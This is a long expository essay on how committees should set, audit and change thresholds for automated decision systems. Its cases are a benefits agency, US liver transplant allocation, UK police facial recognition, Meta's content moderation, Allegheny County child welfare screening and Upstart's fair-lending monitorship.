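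Software can find most but not all of these cases overnight. No database field records that a man stopped taking his insulin because his benefit didn't come, so clerks, applicants and charities should be able to flag cases too. If they and the software flag 600 cases and the committee has time for 60, it should draw some at random from each category. Otherwise the chair will choose, and the committee will read about the people with the most articulate advocates.

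The committee then has to reconstruct each decision by establishing what information the software had on the day, which may differ from what the file contains now, and what the true facts were. It can then change one fact at a time and run the software again. If the fruit packer's score falls from 0.95 to 0.2 when the committee replaces twelve times her August pay with what she earned over the year, and hardly changes when any other fact is changed, the committee has found the cause.

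Cases with bad outcomes can also suggest false causes. If nine of ten evicted families had applied online, a committee might blame the online form, but it should first check how other families applied. If nine in ten of them also used the form, the finding is no evidence against it. Reviewers who know that a family lost its home will judge the refusal more harshly than they would have before the eviction, so at least one of them should decide the case from the original evidence without knowing the outcome.

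Extreme cases, like the cases that Meta's Oversight Board picks, don't show how common a cause is. If 12 of 30 extreme cases involve seasonal workers, the reason may simply be that a union helped those workers complain.

But once the committee knows the cause, it can estimate how many people were wrongly rejected because of it. It might search the year's files and find 200 rejections in which the software multiplied an unusually high month's pay by twelve. If it reads 50 of these at random and 30 are wrongful, about 120 of the 200 people probably qualified, with an interval of roughly 90 to 150. The search also gives the committee a list of names, so the agency can write to all 200 people, which it could not have known to do from the January audit.

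### How exceptions became rules for liver transplants

Doctors who treat liver disease in the United States have turned individual cases into rules for more than twenty years. Since February 2002, the national transplant network has ranked adults waiting for a liver mainly by a score from 6 to 40 known as MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease). It predicts a patient's risk of dying within three months. The original formula was

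MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin in the blood rises as the liver fails, creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. A patient with a bilirubin of 2, an INR of 1.2 and a creatinine of 1 scores 11, which puts him low on the list.

If he also has liver cancer, that score is badly misleading. His liver still works fairly well, but in a few months the tumour may be too large for a transplant to cure him. The formula doesn't account for tumours, so his doctors can request an exception, which is a higher score than his blood tests would give.

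Boards in each of the network's 11 regions used to decide these requests, and similar patients could fare differently depending on where they lived. In May 2019 the National Liver Review Board replaced the regional boards. Its reviewers are doctors from transplant hospitals, divided into groups for adults with liver cancer, adults with other conditions, and children. Five reviewers, chosen at random from the relevant group, vote on each request. If they reject it, the hospital can appeal.

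The Board therefore hears something like complaints, many of them about extreme cases. Its human members replace a score that comes from a formula, and their vote settles the patient's place in the queue, a power that Australian reviewers lack. The Board can't change the formula, which is a matter for the network's liver committee and board of directors.

When doctors keep requesting exceptions for the same reason, the network can write a rule. It gave liver cancer a standard exception from the start. In 2006 specialists met to review other conditions that the score handled badly, and the network later adopted standard criteria for several of them. One is hepatopulmonary syndrome, in which liver disease damages the blood vessels of the lungs. A patient can qualify if the oxygen pressure in her blood is below 60 millimetres of mercury while she breathes ordinary air. Requests that meet these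 criteria don't need a vote, so the reviewers can spend their time on patients whom no rule covers.

Setting the size of the exception was harder than seeing the need for one. In 2002, a patient with a single tumour between 2 and 5 centimetres across, or with two or three tumours up to 3 centimetres each, received 29 points. This was far too generous, as patients with cancer got livers quickly and were less likely to die or become too ill for a transplant than other patients with the same score. The network cut the exception to 24 points in 2003 and to 22 in 2005. From 2015, patients had to wait six months before they got the extra points. Under the 2019 system, most exceptions are worth three points less than the median score of recent transplant recipients in the area, so a patient gets 25 points if the median is 28.

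The doctors had been right about the cause, since the formula did ignore cancer. But they couldn't learn from the cancer cases how many points a tumour should get compared with a failing kidney. To work that out, the network needed the outcomes of everyone on the waiting list, including people for whom nobody had made a request.

Some faults never show up as exceptions. In July 2023 the network adopted a new version of the formula, which also uses sodium and albumin and gives women an extra 1.33 points. Women tend to have less muscle than men and so produce less creatinine, which made their kidneys look healthier under the old score than they were. A doctor looking at one woman's score of 24 could not tell that it should have been 25. The pattern became clear only in the records of thousands of patients.

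### When a memorable case moves a threshold

Suppose a newspaper discovers that the invented agency paid $5,000 to a man who owns three houses. His score was 0.09, just under the 0.1 threshold for automatic approval, and a committee member proposes lowering the threshold to 0.05. The committee can picture the man with three houses, but not the people with scores between 0.05 and 0.1 who qualified, got their money and had no reason to write to the agency.

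The committee can look them up in the January audit. Suppose 5,000 of the year's approvals fell in that band, and the committee drew 200 of them at random and found that 14 (7%) were wrongful. It would then estimate that about 350 of the 5,000 people didn't qualify (with an interval of roughly 190 to 570) and about 4,650 did. Lowering the threshold would send all 5,000 to caseworkers, who already have 20,000 files. The committee may still decide that stopping up to $1.75 million in payments justifies the longer queue, but it will be considering both the 350 people who didn't qualify and the 4,650 who did, instead of one man's case.

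If the landlord had scored 0.02, moving the threshold to 0.05 would not even have stopped his payment. The agency would do better to find out why the software had no information about the houses.

The audit can act as a check only if the committee keeps the two kinds of evidence separate. If it adds 30 extreme cases, all of them wrongful, to a random sample with 20 wrongful rejections in 400, the error rate appears to rise from 5% to 11.6%, even though the software hasn't changed. The committee should also choose the audit's sample before it hears about the year's scandals. Otherwise, someone will be tempted to draw extra files from wherever the latest scandal occurred and treat them as typical.

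A committee shouldn't always treat a low error rate as decisive, because an audit can easily miss a rare but serious harm. If one complaint reveals that the software wrongly stopped payments to someone who then couldn't buy insulin, the committee can have a person check every case involving insulin. This protects the next patient without changing the threshold for everyone else.

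## Who should set the thresholds, and what happened when they were moved

The hypothetical benefits agency approves applications with a risk score below 0.1, rejects those above 0.8 and sends the rest to caseworkers. Whoever chose those thresholds also decided, perhaps without noticing, how bad it is to turn away someone who qualifies, and a short calculation shows how bad they judged it to be.

### Two thresholds from three costs

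Suppose a caseworker's review counts as a loss of 1 unit, a wrongful approval as 10 and a wrongful rejection as 5. Let *r* be the chance that an applicant doesn't qualify. Approving her automatically then has an average loss of 10*r*, because approval is a mistake only if she doesn't qualify. Rejecting her automatically has an average loss of 5(1 − *r*). A review has a loss of 1 whatever her score.

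The agency should choose whichever is cheapest. Approval beats review when 10*r* is less than 1, so when *r* is below 0.1. Rejection beats review when 5(1 − *r*) is less than 1, so when *r* is above 0.8. In general:

- Approve if *r* < (review cost ÷ cost of a wrongful approval).
- Reject if *r* > 1 − (review cost ÷ cost of a wrongful rejection).

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could decline to guess.

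The agency's thresholds therefore make sense if it thinks turning away a qualified applicant is half as bad as paying an unqualified one. Many people would say the reverse. If the agency rates the harm of a wrongful rejection at 20 units instead of 5, because some of the people refused will lose their homes, the upper threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.95. Suppose 500 of the year's automatic rejections scored between 0.85 and 0.95, in addition to the 2,000 between 0.80 and 0.85. With the same software and applicants, caseworkers would get 2,500 more files, and wrongful rejections by the software would fall from about 500 to about 100.

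The formula also explains why the audit could not settle the committee's September decision. Of the 2,000 people in the band from 0.80 to 0.85, about 350 qualified. Reviewing the whole band costs 2,000 units and prevents about 350 wrongful rejections, so the committee should move the threshold only if each wrongful rejection costs more than about 5.7 units.

Review can also be too expensive to use at all. If it cost 4 units, the approval range (below 0.4) and the rejection range (above 0.2) would overlap. The agency should then review nobody and use one threshold, set where automatic approval and automatic rejection cost the same. With these costs, that threshold is one third.

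### What the formula assumes

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated. If one in three applicants with a score of 0.9 qualifies, instead of the one in ten that the score implies, the software will reject applicants it should have sent to a caseworker, and no choice of weights for the different errors will reveal the mistake. The formula also can't help the seasonal workers, because their scores are wrong.

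It also assumes that the caseworker is always right. If her mistakes do an average of 0.5 units of harm per case, the total harm from a deferral is 1.5 units. The thresholds become 0.15 and 0.7, so the software should decide more cases by itself. An agency with poor reviewers can use this to justify automating more, even though training them might be better.

The burden of a review also depends on the length of the queue. An extra file takes an hour of somebody's time, and if the queue is long, it delays everyone behind it too. An agency that moves both thresholds a long way at once may change the queue so much that its original estimate of the burden no longer applies.

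Analysts can measure some of these inputs, such as how often applicants with a given score qualify, how long a review takes and how often caseworkers err. But they have no special authority to decide how much worse it is to leave a family without money than to pay a man who owns three houses, because that is a value judgement. The cost of a review is also partly a value judgement, because it includes the time an applicant spends waiting, and somebody has to decide what that time is worth.

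This suggests that a legislature, a minister or an elected council should say publicly roughly how bad a wrongful approval is compared with a wrongful rejection, and accept the blame if people dislike the answer. A standing committee can then turn that ratio into thresholds, check the calibration and move the thresholds when the facts change. The ratio won't cover everything, since some wrongful rejections are far worse than others. But without one, whoever controls the software decides how to weigh the errors by choosing the threshold, and can describe that choice as technical.

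### A search of 19 million photographs

British police chose a threshold in this way. Police forces use the Police National Database to compare a picture of an unknown person, taken from a security camera or a phone, with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the photographs that score above the threshold. A trained operator checks them and passes any confirmed match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

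The algorithm automatically rejects possible matches that score below the threshold, since nobody looks at those photographs. It defers the others to people and never approves any by itself. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, says that the algorithm makes no decisions, which is true of arrests but not of these rejections.

The ministry commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used pictures of 401 volunteers, all actors, extras or police cadets. The testers mixed one photograph of each volunteer into about 180,000 real custody images, about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. They ran 3,513 searches with the right person in the collection. In another 3,914 searches they left that person's photograph out, so anyone the software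 returned was the wrong person.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it would also return somebody whenever the person searched for wasn't in the database, because it needs a threshold to return nobody.

At a threshold of 0.7, the software returned a wrong person in 32.6% of searches for people who weren't in the collection. That rate fell to 2.7% at 0.8 and to zero at 0.9. The share of searches that found people who were in the collection also fell, from 99.8% to 99.0% and then to 91.9%.

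The averages hide very large differences between groups. The table gives the share of searches that returned a wrong person when the right one was absent, and the share that returned the right person in the top two results when that person was present.

| Person in the picture | Wrong person returned at 0.8 | Right person found at 0.8 | Right person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
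| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

Suppose the police search for 1,000 Black women, 100 of whom are in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, the test rates imply about 99 correct results and about 89 searches that return a stranger. For 1,000 white women, they imply about 99 correct results and one search that returns a stranger. An officer who learns from searches for white suspects that a possible match is nearly always right will be badly misled about Black women.

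The claim that the software errs 100 times as often for some groups comes from these figures, but it is less secure than it sounds because the false match rate for white volunteers as a whole, 0.04%, represents about one search in the whole test. A second such search would have halved the ratio. There is very strong evidence that the rates do differ, since the laboratory found that chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 1,000 tests.

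The people at risk are those in the custody database, because a false match can make one of them a suspect. The person wrongly matched usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture. The laboratory recalculated its results for a set of pictures with the same demographic mix as police arrest records. White men account for 69% of those arrests but would be 29% of the wrong people ranked first at a threshold of 0.7. Asian men would be 27% of the wrong people ranked first, although they account for 7% of the arrests.

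### The higher threshold and its reversal

Jones (2026), as policing minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *Police*, that the laboratory had shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold.

The next month it reversed the order. Internal documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey show that the higher threshold cut the share of searches producing possible matches from 56% to 14% (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" was now returning "results of limited benefit". According to the same documents, the change had greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex.

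At 25,000 searches a month, the change would mean about 10,500 fewer searches returned a possible match. If even one in fifty of those would have identified a rapist, the police had a serious reason to object. They also pointed out that two people check each result. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests caused by searches of the database.

Pete Fussey, who independently reviewed the London police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept its bias. Nobody knew how many people the police had questioned after a false match, which can be distressing even without an arrest.

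Neither argument shows how many of the lost matches were correct. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the searches that had found the right person in the laboratory, but it removed three quarters of all results in use. The forces' old threshold may have been so low that many of their matches were strangers, whom the change was meant to remove. Or the forces' pictures may have been so much worse than the laboratory's clear photographs of volunteers that the right people also scored below the new threshold. The laboratory warned that picture quality can shift the scores. Probably both happened, but the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how much each contributed.

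The council could easily have tested both thresholds on, say, 2,000 old searches in which the police later established who the person was, and counted the correct identifications lost and the strangers removed. It could also have tried thresholds in between. In the laboratory's test at 0.85, the system still found 97.4% of the people who were present, and the false match rate fell to 0.2%, though it was 1.2% for Black women. Officers could have kept working with the same leads while the council decided.

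With that evidence, the argument would have been about the effort and harm involved, as it should be. Suppose that finding the right person is worth 100 units, checking a possible match takes 1 unit of effort, and putting a stranger under suspicion does *h* units of harm. The software should return a photograph only if the chance that it shows the right person is above (1 + *h*) ÷ (100 + *h*). If officers catch every mistake before it affects anyone, *h* is close to zero and a 1% chance is enough. If *h* is 20, the chance has to be above 17.5%. The police relied on their checks to keep *h* small, but their critics doubted those checks. Somebody would also have had to work out the chance that corresponds to each similarity score, because a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the match is right.

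### Who knew, and when

According to Jones, ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, the same month that the police chiefs reversed the change. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), issued on December 5, said that the office had learned of the bias only the week before. The office called this disappointing, given its regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

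The Commissioner could not object to the threshold because nobody had told him it was in dispute. The people who benefited from more matches made the whole decision, and nobody represented the people in the photographs. Outsiders cannot judge whether the police chiefs made the right choice, because the Home Office and the council would not say which threshold the police were using afterwards.

The published figures allow a guess at the police's operational threshold. The Home Office says that at this setting, the software finds a person who is in the collection in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, reaching that rate required a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At 0.75, when the person searched for wasn't in the collection, the software returned a stranger in 38.5% of searches for Black women and 1.6% of searches for white men.

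The Home Office responded to the findings by asking the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate, including whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 31, 2026, and that 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. That share is even higher than the 56% before the threshold changed, although the mix of searches and pictures may also have changed.

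Inspectors found that officers sometimes relied on a possible match without enough other checks. Police did not always record their use of the software, and they kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. These findings weaken the case for the lower threshold more than the bias does, because the Home Office and the police had defended the setting by pointing to human checks that turned out to be unreliable. The lack of reported wrongful arrests is also weaker evidence if a person can become a suspect without anyone recording why. The software can also wrongly match someone whose photograph the police should have deleted.

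Scotland has even less evidence. Its biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, said nobody could assess whether Police Scotland's searches were reliable or fair, because the force did not audit them, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish police hold almost no data on facial recognition use*.

### A better algorithm still needs a threshold

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm and says it can be used at settings with no significant difference between groups. It planned to test the algorithm in operation early in 2026. In March, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both houses of Parliament, asked in its letter *Facial recognition technology* (2026) whether the police were still using the old algorithm outside that test, and whether they would have to keep the new one to the settings without significant bias.

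If police forces can lower the threshold when they want more leads, the new software's results at a higher threshold offer no protection. The Home Office says test findings will inform the new system's settings, but that leaves open who may change them later.

Live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by, already has this problem. The laboratory recommended a threshold of 0.64 for it, and the Home Office adopted that figure, but Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that police can choose a lower one. Because they can do so without asking anybody, the default is only advice. (The live system uses different software, so its 0.64 can't be compared with the 0.8 in the custody searches.)

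The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on November 4, promised a new law and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. A standard could set the highest acceptable false match rate for each group and require the police to use a threshold that meets it. That would be better than writing a threshold of 0.9 into law, because the right threshold changes whenever the police change the software or the kind of picture they search with.

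### Meta moves its thresholds both ways

Meta's software estimates the likelihood that a post breaks the rules, and acts automatically if the estimate reaches a set threshold. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, the company lowered some of these thresholds for the region. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that month, Meta had normally hidden a comment as hostile only when the estimate reached 80%, but it cut this threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories.

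If those percentages were accurate, three in four of the comments hidden at the 25% mark were innocent. Someone who hides a comment at 80% treats silencing an innocent person as four times as bad as leaving up a hostile comment, while someone who hides it at 25% treats it as only a third as bad. Meta changed the relative weight of the two errors by a factor of twelve, for people in one place, during a war in which they urgently needed to be heard. Meta may have been right to fear that hostile comments would lead to violence, but few engineers would expect changing a setting to involve such a large decision about values.

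The Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on individual posts, reviewed two removals made after Meta lowered its thresholds. One was a video showing injured children after a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed it from Instagram and then rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Board selected the case. In its December 2023 decision, the Board said the lower thresholds had made Meta more likely to remove posts that broke no rule. It also noted that Meta had not put the thresholds back by December 11, although the company had described the measures as temporary.

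The size of the effect is hard to establish. Meta said it removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of Hebrew and Arabic content in the first three days after the attack. People were also posting far more violent material then, so the count doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds. Meta could have isolated it by recording each post's score and counting the posts that fell between the old and new thresholds. A random sample of those posts would then have shown how many innocent ones the change removed.

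On January 7, 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company's systems would need much higher confidence before removing a post, and that for less serious violations the company would mostly wait for someone to complain. He wrote that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes.

Meta's integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Worldwide, Meta removed about a third fewer posts from Facebook and Instagram. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%.

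Mistakes fell by half, while violent posts rose by two or three in every 10,000 views. That increase seems small, but Facebook has billions of views a day, so a great many people saw things they would rather not have seen. Removing fewer posts also reduces mistaken removals even if the software becomes no more accurate. If Meta had cancelled a third of its removals at random, mistakes would have fallen by a third.

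The figures don't isolate the effect of the thresholds either, because Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct on the same day and reduced its automatic searches for lesser violations. Meta also attributed part of the rise in bullying to a spike in such posts in March. The Board complained in April 2025 that Meta had announced the changes hastily, without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. Meta could have measured the thresholds' effect by first raising them for a few randomly chosen groups of users.

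### What an 18 means in Allegheny County

Call screeners at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline see a score from 1 to 20 that ranks a child's estimated risk against that of children in past reports. The tool's developers sorted those earlier children by the model's estimate of their chance of removal from home within two years, then divided them into twenty equal groups. A child who scores 18 has a higher estimated risk than about 85% of those children. That risk could be 10% or 60%, so a score of 18 doesn't mean a 90% chance of harm.

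The county's threshold of 18 for a "mandatory" investigation picks out roughly the riskiest 15% of the children in the old data. This is a sensible way to match the number of investigations to the number of investigators, but a poor way to decide how much danger justifies an investigation. If every family in the county became half as risky and the developers then regrouped the scores, the tool would still flag roughly 15% of children.

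Screeners also act on families, and the county gives each family the highest score of any child in the report. If each child had a separate 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, a family with one child would have a 15% chance of reaching the threshold and a family with four would have a 48% chance. Siblings share much of their data, so the true difference is smaller, but large families are still more likely to reach the threshold. The rule has some merit, because a social worker should visit if even one of four children is in danger, and averaging the scores could hide that child's risk.

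In 2023 Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, audited such choices in *The Devil is in the Details*. They argued that the tool's design decisions worked as policy decisions. For example, the way the developers grouped the scores gave a misleading picture of how risky the families were. The auditors also objected to variables that record whether a person has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. A person can't change these variables, so a mother who was jailed at 19 will still have that recorded at 35.

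The American Civil Liberties Union campaigns against such tools, and the county can fairly reply that any way of grouping scores will look arbitrary to somebody. Past jail stays may also help to predict which children the authorities will remove, but removal is an official decision, so a model can predict it well by learning whom officials already distrust. The auditors' main point holds whatever one thinks of the tool. A committee that could only move the threshold from 18 to 19 could not change any of these choices, and some of them affect more families than the threshold does.

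### The harm in correcting every error

A conscientious committee that meets often may want to adjust the threshold after every audit. The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel to show why this can make things worse. Marbles dropped through a funnel held over a mark on a table land scattered around the mark, because each one bounces a little differently. If a marble happens to land two centimetres to the left and someone moves the funnel two centimetres to the right to compensate, marbles dropped from the new position will scatter around a point two centimetres too far right.

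Call the random error of each drop *e*, and suppose the errors are independent with variance σ². If nobody touches the funnel, each marble misses by its own *e*, and the variance of the misses is σ². If somebody corrects fully after every drop, the funnel is always off by the opposite of the last error. Each marble then misses by

*e*(now) − *e*(last time),

and the variance of that is σ² + σ² = 2σ². The conscientious adjuster has doubled the variance.

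The benefits agency can do the same thing with its audits. Suppose the true rate of wrongful rejections is steady at 5%, and the committee reviews 400 rejections a year. By chance, the audits will mostly show rates between 3% and 7%. One January the result is 3%. The committee decides that caseworkers are spending too much time on doubtful cases and lowers the upper threshold to bring the rate back to 5%. Because the true rate was already 5%, the change raises it to 7%, and the agency wrongly rejects around 200 more people in a year because of an unlucky sample.

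Smaller corrections do less damage. If the committee corrects only a fraction *k* of each apparent error, the variance eventually settles at 2σ² ÷ (2 − *k*). Correcting half of each error raises the variance by a third, and correcting a fifth raises it by about 11%. But smaller corrections also slow the committee's response to real change. If the true rate jumps and stays there, a committee that corrects a fifth of the gap each year closes only about half of it in three years. Larger samples are a better remedy, because they reduce the random error itself. With 1,600 files instead of 400, chance alone would almost never produce a result of 7%.

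Deming's argument doesn't excuse the British police chiefs, because a fall from 56% to 14% across a national database's searches is far too large to be chance. Their mistake was to change the threshold and then change it back without learning how many of the lost matches were correct.

### Safeguards before and after a change

A trial run avoids much of this trouble. To test an upper threshold of 0.85, the agency could spend three months sending caseworkers a random half of the applications that score between 0.80 and 0.85. About 500 people would be in that band, so caseworkers would decide about 250 extra cases. The agency would learn how many of those applicants qualified and how much longer everyone else waited. Once the trial ended, it should have caseworkers review the other half too, since it would have good reason to think that dozens of those applicants qualified.

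Lowering the rejection threshold is easier to test than raising it, because caseworkers have already decided the applications that would be affected. If a budget officer proposes lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75, the agency can look up how many applicants with scores in that range were approved by caseworkers. The software would have rejected those people under the new threshold.

The committee should also say in advance how much evidence it needs. Suppose the minister has ruled that one wrongful rejection counts as much as eight reviews. Sending the band to caseworkers is then worthwhile if more than 12.5% of the people in it qualify. The January audit found that 14 of 80 qualified, or 17.5%, but the interval ran from roughly 10% to 27%, so the true share might be below 12.5%. If 56 of 320 had qualified, the interval would have been about 13% to 22%, which is enough evidence because all of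 it is above 12.5%.

Demanding this much evidence for every change would favour whatever threshold the agency started with. While the committee waits for 240 more files, the software keeps rejecting people. The committee should accept weaker evidence for a change that adds human review than for one that removes it, because the agency can easily undo the added review. This argument is weaker when the queue is already months long, since deferring more people may hurt them as much as rejecting them.

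Once the committee has decided, it should publish the old and new thresholds, the expected change in each kind of error and the harm it assumed each kind would cause. The usual objection, that publishing helps people cheat, has some force for payment fraud, where a criminal can send small test payments until one goes through. It has very little for custody photographs, because suspects can't adjust their faces to get a particular score. Where secrecy is necessary, the operator can publish the error rates for each group and give the thresholds only to a regulator. If the British police had done this in October 2024, the Information Commissioner would have known about the dispute a year earlier.

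An emergency may leave no time for a trial. Meta could not have spent three months testing its thresholds in October 2023, but it could have set the lower thresholds to expire after, say, 30 days. The software would then have restored the old ones unless a named executive renewed the change and published a reason. Ordinary changes also need a review date, late enough for the outcomes to be known. When the police reversed their change, they had a month of complaints about missing leads, but many of the investigations that would have shown whether those leads were useful can't have finished by then.

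## Whether committees get the access, independence and power they need

To run a good trial of a new threshold, a committee needs the operator to let it see the scores and the files. The trial helps applicants only if the operator then acts on the result. Upstart, an American lender, gave an outside monitor detailed data under a contract. New York City gave a task force a broad legal mandate but little information. West Midlands Police, in England, show their algorithms to a committee that publishes its minutes but can only advise.

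### Why Upstart accepted a monitor

Upstart runs a lending platform whose software approves and prices personal loans for banks and investors, using applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students were paying more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. Several senators wrote to the company, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, also took up the matter.

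In December 2020 Upstart and the two groups signed the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), which made Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, the independent monitor. Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for the work, but the fee could not depend on the findings. Upstart had to provide the data the tests required and could not dismiss the monitor without good cause.

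Upstart also promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations. In return, the two groups promised not to sue over discrimination on its platform while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups' only recourse was to end the agreement and sue over the discrimination itself, because they could not ask a court to enforce the recommendation.

The monitor reviewed automated decisions in bulk, which is one of a standing committee's four jobs. It did not handle complaints or review extreme cases, and it could not change a threshold.

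### How the monitor tested the software

According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the software first predicts the chance that an applicant will default and the chance that she will repay early, which also affects what investors earn. It turns these predictions into an interest rate, then compares that rate with the maximum each bank has set. If her rate is too high for every bank whose basic requirements she meets, the software rejects her. The banks were not parties to the agreement.

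Lenders don't usually know the race of people who apply for personal loans, so the monitor estimated it from surnames and addresses. An applicant with an estimated even chance of being Black or white was given half weight in each group. This method can work for averages over many people, but not for deciding whether the software treated one applicant unfairly.

The monitor then compared approval rates as ratios. For example, if a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio is 42 divided by 50, or 0.84. The monitor looked for a fairer model whenever the ratio was below 0.90 and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. In early 2021 only the ratio for Black applicants failed this test, and it still failed a year later. The public never learned the actual ratio, because the agreement barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's specific results.

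A low ratio doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, since groups can differ in income or debt. Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, the next question is whether the lender could meet its legitimate business needs with a model that does less harm to the group. The monitor had enough access to try building such a model.

### Two alternative models

The monitor's technical team retrained Upstart's model with many combinations of its variables and settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) compares two of the resulting models with Upstart's own. Upstart measures accuracy with an error score, where lower is better.

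| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Both models would have approved more Black applicants, and Model 4 would have brought every tested group's ratio to at least 0.90. Upstart would have collected more in fees because more people would have borrowed. Its banks and investors would have borne the direct losses, and Upstart feared they would take their money elsewhere.

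The dispute was about whether 4.8 points mattered. Upstart's error score is an average over tests on different parts of its data, and the monitor calculated that this average had a standard error of 10 points. If Upstart repeated the tests on similar data, the new average would fall within 10 points of the true one about 68% of the time. The monitor reasoned that a company willing to launch a model with that much uncertainty must consider any score in that range acceptable. Model 2's score was in the range, but Model 4's was not.

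Upstart replied that one should test both models on the same data and look at the difference. If *A* and *B* are the two models' error scores, the variance of the difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*).

Suppose each score has a standard error of 10 and the correlation between them is 0.99, because the same borrowers are hard to predict with either model. The variance of the difference is then 100 + 100 − 198 = 2, so its standard error is only 1.4 points. A gap of 4.8 points would be more than three standard errors, so it would almost certainly be real.

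Upstart was right about this. The monitor's range also shrinks as the company runs more tests. With 15 tests instead of five, the range would be about 5 points, and Model 2 would barely fall within it. With enough tests, the range would exclude nearly every alternative, even though the loss to investors would not change.

But a real difference can still be too small to matter, and the monitor had the better evidence on this point. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used to train it, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This result is only suggestive, because the monitor had to use simplified models and information from the later loans had influenced the choice of variables. Model 2 also predicted who would default almost exactly as well as Upstart's model.

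The 3.6% fall in profit supports Upstart, since few investors would call that trivial. However, the estimate assumes that Upstart's model predicts correctly, and the monitor found signs that it expected too many defaults. Even with excellent access, the monitor could not measure the profit from rejected applicants who would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. The agreement did not require Upstart's banks to approve some rejected applicants at random.

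### How the monitoring ended

Upstart updated its software before the monitor had finished, so Model 2 became an alternative to a model the company no longer used. Quick updates mattered a great deal to Upstart. Until June 2022, a letter from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) protected its lending algorithm from charges under fair lending law. RegReport's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022) says Upstart gave up the letter so that it could change its models without additional review.

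After the update, the monitor sensibly recommended a method for Upstart to use on every future model, rather than an outdated model. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the company adopted nearly all of the monitor's advice. It improved its tests before each update, searched for alternatives when a ratio fell below 0.90, and limited the use of variables that might stand in for old age.

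Upstart would not accept the monitor's rule on how much accuracy a fairer model could lose. It said its business depended on making the most accurate predictions possible, because its investors were highly sensitive to errors. The monitor answered that a company that insists on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, because it built the original to be accurate. Even an elaborate testing programme could then become "window-dressing". The two sides could not agree, and the monitoring ended on March 27, 2024.

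The agreement made this dispute likely because it called for alternatives that would "maintain the Model's predictiveness" without giving a number. In 2020, before anyone knew which models would pass, the parties could have agreed on the largest loss of accuracy or profit that Upstart would have to accept.

Upstart says its own method can also reduce disparities substantially. The monitor did not verify this claim, though it may be true. The company planned to use its newest search technique to reduce disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80, so it would use an older technique at a ratio of 0.84.

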